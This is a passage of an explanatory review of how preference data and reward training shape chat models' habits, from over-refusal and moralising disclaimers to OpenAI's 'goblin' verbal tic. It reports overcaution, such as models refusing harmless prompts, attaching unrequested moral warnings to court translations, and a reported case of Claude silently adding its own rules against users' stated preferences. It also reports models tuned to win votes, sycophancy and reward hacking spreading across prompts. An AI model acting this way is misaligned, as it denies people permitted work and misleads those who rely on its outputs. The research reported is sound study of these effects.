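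They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data with only a few features at a time, broke each difference down into about four of 32 possible features. A language model then read examples and named each feature, for instance "uses emojis". A regression that controlled for length estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. On average, predictions based on these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

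The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Raters generally liked direct answers and visible structure. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values and everyday advice, direct and relevant answers were 36 points more likely to win, and answers in paragraphs instead of bullet points were 48 points less likely to win. In LMArena votes, answers with headings, lists and bold type were 19 points more likely to win.

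The datasets contradict one another on other matters. Reddit users and LMArena voters favour flippant jokes, which raters in HH-RLHF dislike. LMArena voters also favour an informal tone, which counts heavily against an answer in PRISM, a dataset about controversial topics. The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. On LMArena, refusing a request counted 31 points against an answer, the largest effect there, and the winning answer often contained unsafe material. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request counted 14 points against an answer. A developer who pools these datasets gives the reward model conflicting training signals about the same behaviour.

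Raters, like Fein and colleagues' reward models, penalise expressions of doubt. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from this never to admit uncertainty, when raters may only have wanted an answer where one was possible.

In Community Alignment, raters were 34 points less likely to choose answers that emphasised sustainability. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with the questions, so the raters seem to have penalised irrelevance, as users would want. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to penalise the subject itself, even when a user has asked about it.

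Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, reached similar conclusions about arena votes by another route. They had a language model say which of two answers showed more of a given trait, and compared its choices with the votes. Their measure, called strength, is

$$\text{strength} = (2p - 1) \times q$$

where *q* is the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait, and *p* is how often voters chose the answer with more of it in those pairs. A strength of 0 means the trait tells you nothing about the vote.

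In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 and verbosity 0.16. Factual correctness came third at 0.11, followed by examples and confidence at 0.10 each. A strength of 0.17 means that voters chose the more structured answer at least 58% of the time when the answers differed in structure, close to the 57% in the sign-off example. Refusals and admissions of uncertainty both had a strength of −0.05. Many factual errors are harder to notice than formatting, and the measure cannot separate traits that tend to occur together, so the figures are not evidence that voters cared more about formatting than truth.

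### Votes and clicks from the public

Arena rankings attract attention, so developers have a reason to give voters what they like. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while a related experimental version was running on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues gave the released model the same prompts as the arena version and compared their answers. The arena version was more verbose (a strength of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum), used more bold and italic text (0.96) and was more enthusiastic (0.95). It was also somewhat worse at following a requested output format. Voters in 2024 had rewarded verbosity and formatting, so the differences fit a model tuned to win votes, though the answers alone are not enough to establish how Meta trained it. The site's operators have published methods that control for formatting and sentiment in the rankings.

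The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in the same month had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks rather than votes between two answers. A user who clicks sees only one answer, often about their own work or opinions. Bharadwaj and colleagues' paid raters, who read replies to opinions that were not their own, chose the flattering version only half the time. Flattery may please people more when it is directed at them.

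That would explain why clicks did so much damage, but it is a guess. OpenAI's account describes one complicated update, and outsiders cannot rerun the training without the clicks to test the guess. Sycophancy can also arise without clicks, since Fein and colleagues found it in reward models trained on selected preference pairs.

### Is a taste for lists or long answers a mistake?

There is good evidence that people prefer lists, and if they do, a reward model that favours lists is working as intended. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the structured version of an answer almost nine times out of ten, more often than raters had chosen lists in the uncontrolled training data. Movva and colleagues found the same preference after controlling for length. Lists are easier to scan than paragraphs, and a developer who overrode such a consistent preference would be putting their own taste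 above the users'.

Favouring length is harder to defend. Chatbot Arena voters prefer longer answers, and so do experts, whose preference for verbosity has a strength of about 0.31 in MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same answers. Longer answers often contain more steps, more examples and more of what the user needed. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues added words and little else, people usually chose the shorter version. Raters apparently like what tends to come with length, so a reward model that gives credit for length itself does not reflect their preferences.

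Judges with less expertise may also rely on appearances. In MultiPref, the strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The preference for structure rose in the same order, from about 0.23 among experts to 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models use simpler rules of thumb. But the differences are small, and the experts still favoured both traits.

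Even a sincere preference can be a poor guide to how a model should write all the time. A rater comparing two answers to one question doesn't see the same headings, or the same compliment, at the start of every reply for a month, so their labels don't reflect how tiresome that becomes. Preferences also differ between people. In Community Alignment, the choice between paragraphs and lists divided raters more than any other feature, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

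The main problem with structure is that training exaggerates a real preference. Under the odds formula with β = 0.1, the 65.5% preference for lists in the Skywork data would raise the share of replies with lists from 5% to about 97%, and the 54.4% preference for jargon would raise its share from 5% to about 24%. Real training would not follow these figures exactly, for the reasons given earlier, and raters chose some of those lists for their content. But a model trained this way would tend to give lists to nearly everyone, including people who prefer paragraphs.

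## Why do chat models moralise and attach warnings?

LMArena voters mark refusals down more than anything else, and reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. A model trained only on preferences like these should answer bluntly. Developers probably introduce the moralising and warnings when they train for safety, using example refusals, labels that favour cautious answers, and heavy scoring penalties for harm.

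Safety fine-tuning can produce moralising in three ways. Developers teach models to explain their refusals, and models can carry these explanations over to requests they should simply answer. Models can also learn to react to alarming words rather than to actual danger. Finally, if training penalises a harmful answer far more than a needless warning, a model scores higher by warning nearly everyone.

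### Refusals that come with reasons

Developers who write example refusals usually include a reason and an alternative. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusal styles ranging from bare denials to criticism of the request, and cites user studies in which people generally preferred explanations and alternatives. In another user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help the least negative. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, although those refusals seem to have concerned questions the model couldn't answer rather than unsafe ones. Raters who compare two refusals will therefore tend to choose the one with reasons.

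Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate whole examples, including the sentences about ethics and safety that people reasonably prefer in a refusal. When a request only slightly resembles the harmful ones in those examples, the model may help but still add such sentences.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train an assistant that would engage with harmful requests and explain its objections. Their earlier assistant had often evaded difficult questions, partly because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful prompts according to written principles, and fine-tuned it on the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices became the preference data for harmlessness. People supplied the preference data for helpfulness.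 Bai and colleagues used both sets of data in reinforcement learning.

When the researchers trained the model too long, some replies became harsh. Others gained boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which appeared in answers to most of the hostile test prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. This looks like over-optimisation, with a phrase that suits a few distressed users becoming a standard part of replies. The researchers reported this as an observation, without a rate. It shows that reinforcement learning can amplify moral language, but not how often ordinary users of that model would have seen it.

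### Alarming words

If most training examples that contain the word "bomb" end in a refusal, a model can predict many of the refusals from the word alone, and it will do badly on a question about bath bombs.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta tested the effect of safety data in their 2023 paper on Llama 2. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added safety examples in steps, up to about 100,000. Safety scores improved and average helpfulness held steady, but the models trained on more safety data answered some questions more conservatively. The researchers then counted false refusals, their term for over-refusal. These were rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous. On both sets, the rate rose with the amount of safety data. The models had particular trouble with words that often occur in unsafe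 prompts, such as "bomb".

Because only the amount of safety data changed, this is good evidence that the data caused the extra refusals. It also shows how an average can hide the problem, since a developer who looked only at ordinary prompts would have seen almost nothing wrong.

The most famous case from that period involved the computing term "kill", which means to stop a running program, or process, on a Linux computer. Lambert reproduces a reply in which Llama 2 Chat declined to explain how to harm "Linux processes or any other living being" and added that ending any process or life form was unethical. The reply is both a refusal and a lecture, and only the verb seems to have prompted it.

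Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, also in 2023, around prompts of this kind. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts, without which a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Llama 2, with Meta's original instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused about another fifth. The researchers suggested that models were overreacting to particular words and phrases.

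Cui and colleagues followed in 2024 with OR-Bench, which uses language models to generate test prompts. It contains more than 80,000 prompts that look risky but are meant to be harmless, and a smaller set of harder ones. Across the models they tested, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. This suggests that many developers made their models safer partly by making them more cautious about everything. The correlation doesn't show that this trade-off is unavoidable, however, because the models differed in many other ways.

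Test designers still use sensitive vocabulary to provoke needless refusals, as in the two test sets of *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025). Such tests show that wording affects whether a model refuses, but a model that passes them may react to subtler cues.

### Unequal penalties

A model could understand a question perfectly well and still have reason to hedge, because it can't know who is asking. Suppose training gives a direct answer +1 if the request is benign and −20 if it is harmful. A hedged answer, with warnings and some details left out, earns +0.5 either way. These numbers are invented. If the chance of harm is *p*, the direct answer's average score is

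$$(1-p)\times 1 + p\times(-20) = 1 - 21p$$

This exceeds 0.5 only when *p* is below 0.5/21, or about 2.4%.

The odds formula from earlier shows how these averages become habits. Suppose 5% of answers are hedged before training, β is 0.1, and the reward model gives each answer its average score over everyone who might send the prompt.

| Chance of harm | Average score, direct answer | Average score, hedged answer | Share hedged after training |
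|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| 3% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.50 | 93% |

At a 3% chance of harm, 97 of every 100 people who ask are harmless, yet training makes hedging more common for all of them. Because the last column changes so steeply, a single alarming word can have a large effect. If "kill" raises the estimated chance of harm from 1% to 5%, the model goes from almost never hedging to nearly always hedging.

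The threshold depends on how much raters mind a hedge. If they barely mind and give a hedged answer 0.9, the direct answer scores higher on average only when the chance of harm is below about 0.5%. If needless hedging annoys them and they give it only 0.2, the threshold rises to 3.8%. Raters may be too lenient about hedging because, unlike users, they don't see the same caveat every day.

A large penalty for harm can be reasonable, since detailed help with a poisoning could lead to a death, and no number of pleased users makes up for that. The +0.5 assumed for a hedged answer to a harmful request is more questionable. The answer may deserve it if it leaves out the dangerous details. A warning can also prevent an accident, such as mixing bleach and vinegar. But adding a paragraph about the value of human life to full poisoning instructions doesn't make them less useful to a poisoner. If a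 reward model scores the answer higher for that paragraph anyway, training rewards answers that look more cautious but are just as dangerous.

Developers don't publish their actual penalties, so this calculation shows only that unequal penalties would be enough to produce the habit. Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF raters marked down compliance with violent or illegal requests, which gives some support to the assumed direction of the inequality.

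### Fewer refusals, but still warnings

Chat models have since become less likely to refuse harmless questions outright on the older tests. By June 2026, models had largely solved XSTest, according to *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026), but they still refused prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Wuhrmann and colleagues criticise that subset because its designers chose prompts according to whether models refused them, which favours models similar to those used in the selection.

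The researchers based their own test on work at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where staff use language models to draft translations and summaries, and where criminal rulings describe violence and sexual abuse in detail. They selected 100 of the most severe passages from public rulings and produced versions in French, German, Italian and English. They combined these with different tasks and instruction languages to make 5,200 prompts, and gave each model every prompt three times. Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each reply refused the task and whether it added a warning or caveat about the sensitive content.

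| Model | Refused, summaries | Refused, translations | Added a disclaimer, summaries | Added a disclaimer, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma 4, Google's 2026 open-weight model, would look almost perfect on a refusal test, but it attached a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations. The researchers' examples include a sentence calling the events horrific and a note about a deeply disturbing topic. A court clerk needs neither, and readers could take such comments as an attempt to influence how they judge the case. Moral comments also make a translation less faithful, because a translator is supposed to convey what the text contains.

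*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, used two judge models from different families because judge models can have safety biases of their own. Warnings were harder to identify than refusals, with almost perfect agreement between the judges on refusals but only substantial agreement on disclaimers.

The differences between languages suggest a cause in training. Gemma added disclaimers to 41.2% of its translations into English but to only 20–23% of those into the other three languages. Apertus, a Swiss model, added them to 20.4% of its translations into English and at most 5.7% of those into any other language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German. The passages were the same, so their severity can't explain these gaps. Wuhrmann and colleagues think that developers applied safety training unevenly across languages. That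 is plausible, but they did not have the training data to check, and English pretraining text may simply contain more stock warnings for models to learn.

### Safe completions and a question about archery

In 2025, alongside GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", an attempt to change what safety training rewards. Older training had largely taught models to either answer or refuse a request. The new method bases the reward on the answer itself, which should be as helpful as the safety rules allow. If the information requested has both peaceful and dangerous uses, the model might give a general answer without the operational details.

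Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI explained the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses a reward equal to the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. An unsafe answer gets a low reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal also gets a low reward because its helpfulness score is near zero. OpenAI reported that the method made its models safer on dual-use questions and more helpful than refusal training had.

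Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores removes the incentive to refuse everything doubtful, but it can leave an incentive to hedge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a direct answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness but an overcautious grader gives it 0.6 for safety. Its reward is 0.6. A guarded version that scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety earns a higher reward, 0.7. The direct answer would have earned 1.0 if the grader had correctly judged it safe. A misjudged risk that used to lead to a refusal could therefore lead to a cautious, qualified answer instead.

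OpenAI later published a similar reply in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of a new model on 3 March 2026. The company acknowledged feedback that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem "overly cautious or preachy". That model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or opened with defensive or moralising remarks. OpenAI illustrated the change with a user who wanted help calculating trajectories for very long-distance archery.

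GPT-5.2 Instant began with "Yes", then declined to help with hitting a real target at long range, saying this could make a weapon more effective. It listed five kinds of help as safe, including calculations with fictional numbers and a simulator for a story. It gave the standard formulas for range, height and flight time only after this list. It ended by asking whether the question was about a game, a story, physics or real archery, and promised a "safe version" whatever the answer.

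GPT-5.3 Instant's reply included a request for the weight of the bow and arrow, the distance and the wind, along with a worked example. An arrow leaving the bow at about 91 metres per second would travel about 845 metres without air resistance, while a real one would typically travel 200 to 350 metres.

The long preamble in the older reply added very little safety. The reply withheld help with a real shot but gave the formula for the range, which anyone could use with the figures for their own bow. It inconvenienced the user as a refusal would, and would have delayed a malicious archer only slightly.

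GPT-5.2 Instant probably had safe-completion training, since OpenAI had adopted the method with GPT-5, but the announcement doesn't link the preachiness to any stage of training. OpenAI is also describing its own improvement, with examples it chose. The announcement includes percentages for the reduction in factual errors but no figure for how often lectures occur.

Another of OpenAI's examples suggests that the habit did not disappear entirely. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant opened with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". OpenAI presented the new reply as an improvement because it left this statement out. But the new reply still opens with a reassurance that the difficulty isn't usually a sign of something wrong with the person. A later heading suggests that the user might not be the problem, and near the end there is another reassurance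 that this is no personal failure. These unrequested reassurances are milder than the original one and more spread out.

### Complaints about Claude

Users of Anthropic's Claude made similar complaints in 2026. These are anecdotes, and people annoyed by a model are more likely to write about it than people who aren't.

In *I used to love Claude* (Android Authority, July 2026), a fiction writer describes how Claude had begun to preach and add cautious "honest notes". The writer wanted help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, even after the writer explained that the story was fiction. When the writer tried the same prompts in a new conversation with Claude Sonnet 5, it went along with the idea without comment. The writer suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards after a dispute with the American government, but offered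 no evidence beyond the timing. Of about half a dozen later chats, only one met with real resistance.

Models choose their words partly at random, which could explain the contradictory replies. Wuhrmann and colleagues repeated identical prompts and attributed 27% of the variation in behaviour to this randomness. An unchanged model could therefore refuse a request one day and answer it cheerfully the next. Showing that a model had become preachier would require sending many prompts, several times each, to both the old and new versions.

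Pearl (2026) reports a different complaint in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. The head of a dating company claimed that Claude, while working on the company's software, had silently added rules to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He said some such reports looked like "overcaution", in which the model becomes too attached to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. If the claim is accurate, the model acted on a moral judgement without stating it. This is arguably worse than lecturing, because a user can see a lecture and object.

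### Counting lectures inside helpful answers

Refusal tests measure whether the model helped, so a full answer followed by a paragraph of moral advice would normally pass. The archery reply from GPT-5.2 Instant would be hard to score on such a test. XSTest's category of partial refusal catches some of these replies. Wuhrmann and colleagues' work on disclaimers comes closer, but it covers only warnings about sensitive content in legal texts. There seems to be no established benchmark for how often chat models give unrequested moral advice in otherwise helpful answers.

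General tests of behaviour are too broad to show whether newer models lecture less. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in the company's written rules. GPT-5.3 Instant complied on 84% of them and GPT-5 Instant on 82%, but the published totals combine tone with honesty, safety and much else.

Judges seem able to recognise moralising. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, including "moralizing tendency". Each model judged every pair twice, with the answers in a different order, and the main analysis used only verdicts that stayed the same. When two judges both gave such a verdict, they agreed on which answer moralised more 95.9% of the time, compared with 85.2% for factual accuracy. Judges who disagreed about which answer was better overall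 agreed about the moralising just as often.

The agreement is partly due to the researchers discarding unclear cases. Averaged over all 87 attributes, it fell from 90.7% to 76.5% when they used a single reading of each pair. On average, a judge found a clear difference in moralising in only about 22% of pairs, compared with 70% for verbosity. The study also compared answers from existing datasets, so it doesn't show how often a current chatbot lectures users.

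To count moralising replies properly, judges would need a definition they could apply to a single reply. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which covers many genres of text but not chatbot replies, uses three criteria: a moral value, an explicit or implied demand, and an argument linking them. "Eating eggs may be unfair to hens, so consider avoiding them" meets all three. For chat models, judges would also have to check whether the user had asked for a moral opinion.

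The nearest existing measurement is in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (Peterson, 2024), which examined how models respond when people announce what they intend to do. Peterson wrote 2,016 statements based on a list of actions that people had already rated for morality, varying the tone and sometimes reversing the moral sense. In one, the speaker had been taught to be good but was going to harm animals with no regrets. Because the statements contain no question, any praise or criticism in the reply is unrequested. Six models from different developers replied, and GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each reply as praise, criticism or neutral.

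Between 61% and 72% of the replies were not neutral. The models' judgements mostly matched human ones, with rank correlations between 0.65 and 0.81. The models differed much more on politics than on moral actions. Claude 3 Sonnet took a position on 30% of statements about world leaders and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 91%, while their rates for moral actions were 64% and 71% respectively.

These percentages overstate moralising in the sense used here. They combine praise with criticism, and many of the statements invite a reaction. For example, few people would want a neutral reply to someone planning to hurt animals. The labelling instructions also counted phrases such as "it's important to consider" as criticism. Some replies were still clear cases of moralising. When a user announced that they were overwhelmed and were "just gonna be a feminist", Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to have no strong opinion on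 feminism. It then responded as if feminism were a symptom of distress, recommending meditation or counselling and advising against rash decisions.

Peterson argues that a model can't always stay neutral and also express the disapproval that most people would think right, and that no clear line separates a political choice from a moral one. The experiment is dated, since developers have replaced all six models.

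### Is reinforcement learning from human feedback to blame?

Peterson presumes that post-training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), causes most of the praise, but leaves the question open. Many users were less careful in 2023, and blamed "too much RLHF" when chat models refused to kill Linux processes.

Lambert disagrees with this explanation. He thinks the refusals largely reflected an overly cautious period in development. Safety was one of the qualities that developers could reliably increase with RLHF, so they pushed hard for it. The same method could have produced a bolder model if they had rewarded boldness. He adds that the explanation faded very quickly.

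Several findings support Lambert's argument. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues trained models by imitation alone, without preference data or reinforcement learning. A few hundred safety examples made the models much safer, but too many made them refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. So over-refusal can occur without RLHF. Reinforcement learning doesn't make warnings inevitable either, since Qwen3 was trained with it and added no disclaimers in the Swiss court test. This may be because its developer rewarded caution less rather than because the model judges danger better, but either explanation is consistent with Lambert's argument.

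Constitutional AI, by contrast, reports that longer training made replies harsher and filled them with boilerplate, though Bai and colleagues wanted neither. The principles invited some moral language, and reinforcement learning produced more of it than they had intended. Lambert's lecture lists over-refusal among the signs of an over-optimised model. A developer can choose a sensible goal and still overshoot it, because the method magnifies small differences in score and a reward model may score caution without regard to context.

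His remark that the story faded also fits refusals better than moralising. Blunt refusals like Llama 2's have mostly disappeared, but Gemma 4 still added disclaimers to a quarter of its translations in 2026, and in March that year OpenAI acknowledged complaints about preachy replies from GPT-5.2 Instant.

Lambert is therefore right that the method does not create a preference for caution. Developers supply that preference through their examples, labels and penalties. It is harder to say how much reinforcement learning adds, because Touvron and colleagues varied the amount of safety data and Bianchi and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. To separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the data, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same safety data, some by imitation alone and others by reinforcement learning at several strengths, and count lectures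 as well as refusals.

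## Why do models bring up things nobody mentioned?

Models sometimes bring up things that have no connection with the request, unlike needless warnings, which usually have some connection, even if it is only an alarming word. In early 2026, ChatGPT described a fault in a product manager's code as a little goblin. The manager later counted more than 20 mentions of goblins in a single conversation without having prompted any, according to Exame (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that other users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

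In *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used in training. Developers rarely explain such habits in this much detail.

### How OpenAI found the source

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither rise seemed especially alarming at the time.

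GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and a second investigation found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in replies using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Choosing it added a system prompt, which is instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt described a playful, wise mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins.

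To compare the two groups fairly, divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the replies:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

On average, replies with the Nerdy personality therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as replies without it. This figure counts every mention, so a reply that mentions goblins five times counts five times.

This concentration helped OpenAI decide where to look, but it didn't show that training was responsible. A model told to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness will probably mention goblins more often than one that hasn't been, whatever its training rewarded. OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the effect.

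OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It tended to score the answers with the creature words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

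The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creature metaphors, though Exame reported it as if it were a share of answers. Each dataset counts once, however much higher its creature answers scored. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the reward had been equally likely to favour or disfavour them in each dataset, 16 or more out of 21 would favour them about once in 75 tries, assuming that the datasets were independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI did not publish the size of the bonus either, and the odds formula shows how much depends on it.

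The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the answers raised their scores. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have removed only the creature from each answer and scored the answer again, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and flattery, but it reported no such test. The distinction may matter little to how the habit grew, because training rewards the whole answer, including the goblin.

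Mother Jones attributed the high scores for goblin references to human evaluators, but OpenAI didn't specify in its account whether the signal came from a reward model trained on people's choices, a language model with a rubric, or something else. The case is good evidence that a reward can produce an irrelevant habit, but it doesn't show that human raters liked the goblin references.

### How the habit spread beyond one personality

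OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of all goblin mentions appeared in replies without it. The odds formula predicts instead that goblins would stay as rare as before in replies without the prompt, because it treats each prompt separately and, where the bonus is zero, multiplies the odds by *e*⁰, which is 1.

The formula describes an ideal model that can adjust its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to any other. A real model uses the same weights for every reply, so training that makes "goblin" more likely after one system prompt may also make it more likely after a different prompt, or with no system prompt.

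OpenAI tested for this by tracking how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, with invented numbers, the share of Nerdy replies mentioning a goblin might go from 1% to 5% while the share of ordinary replies goes from 0.02% to 0.1%. Both shares grow fivefold, so the ratio between them stays at 50 to 1. The mentions can therefore be heavily concentrated in one personality and still spread considerably to the others.

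As with the sign-off, the KL penalty would have done little to stop the spread, even if the training included ordinary prompts. With β at 0.1, the hypothetical rise from 0.02% to 0.1% would reduce the reward by less than 0.0001 points.

Other researchers have observed similar spread in experiments where they controlled the prompts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines how behaviour learned under one system prompt carries over to others, using open models such as Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One such behaviour was reward hacking, or earning credit on a task without properly doing it. When two successive stages of training taught reward hacking, the models did it in 74% to 78% of cases under the second stage's prompt. Under other prompts, the averages in three set-ups were 64.5%, 27% and 71%.

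How far a behaviour spreads evidently varies, and it can carry over almost completely. But the parallel with the goblins is loose, because cheating on a task is a broader behaviour than using a favourite word, and the model had already learned to cheat in the first training stage. Some of the cheating under other prompts may date from then.

### The loop through reused answers

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The earlier figures suggest that total mentions should have fallen by about two-thirds if everyone who had been using Nerdy began to receive ordinary replies. But GPT-5.5, which came out in April and never had a Nerdy option, used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had.

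OpenAI's explanation is a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. The developer uses some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

The fourth step allows a habit to persist without the reward that produced it, because the examples don't indicate that the goblins came from another personality. OpenAI adds that reused answers can also introduce a tic into preference data.

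An example with invented numbers shows how much the reuse could matter. Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of replies and each generation of reinforcement learning multiplies its odds by five. If every new model starts at 0.1%, each finishes at about 0.5%. If each new model instead starts by imitating the last one's answers, the share reaches about 0.5% in the first generation, 2.4% in the second and 11% in the third.

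In this example, the reward makes the behaviour more common, and imitation only keeps it at the new level. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) offers some support for this. As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned a model on its own answers, one per prompt, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. It rose under several other methods that scored, selected or refined the model's answers before training on them. The researchers take this as a sign that selection helps to amplify sycophancy.

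The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, so reusing answers could directly make those mentions more common if the developer kept the highest-scoring answers. In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose which answers to reuse.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were used as verbal tics. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, presumably because they were relevant to the answer. A simple word count would have missed that difference.

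### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins at once. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

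OpenAI therefore added a line to Codex's instructions that forbids the model to mention the six tic creatures, or any other animals or creatures, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in full in Willison, 2026). Futurism's *Creature Feature* reports that Nik Pash, a member of the Codex team, confirmed that the model's tendency to mention goblins was one reason for the ban.

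Some critics thought OpenAI's fix was superficial. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* quotes Andy Berman, chief executive of Runlayer, who described the fix as a system prompt instruction never to talk about goblins. He was largely right about GPT-5.5. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the goblin references. But Berman left out the changes to the reward and the training data, which address the cause OpenAI identified.

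The effect of those changes would show in the models OpenAI has released since, which include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but nobody seems to have published figures for them. Wu and colleagues, whose review covers the period up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in any developer's newest models. The complaints they collected about Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations rather than goblins. A few public posts can't show that the habit has gone, but OpenAI could find out by repeating its own count.

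### How good is the evidence?

Almost all the evidence about GPT models' use of creature words comes from OpenAI's own traffic and training records, which outsiders cannot inspect. The one outside check on the basic pattern comes from Arena, the company behind the public voting site. It plotted how often GPT models had used words such as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" over time, and reported that the phenomenon was real. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reproduces its post. Arena did not instruct GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning creatures, so its users saw the habit unsuppressed. The plot shows that the words appeared outside OpenAI's own products, but not why.

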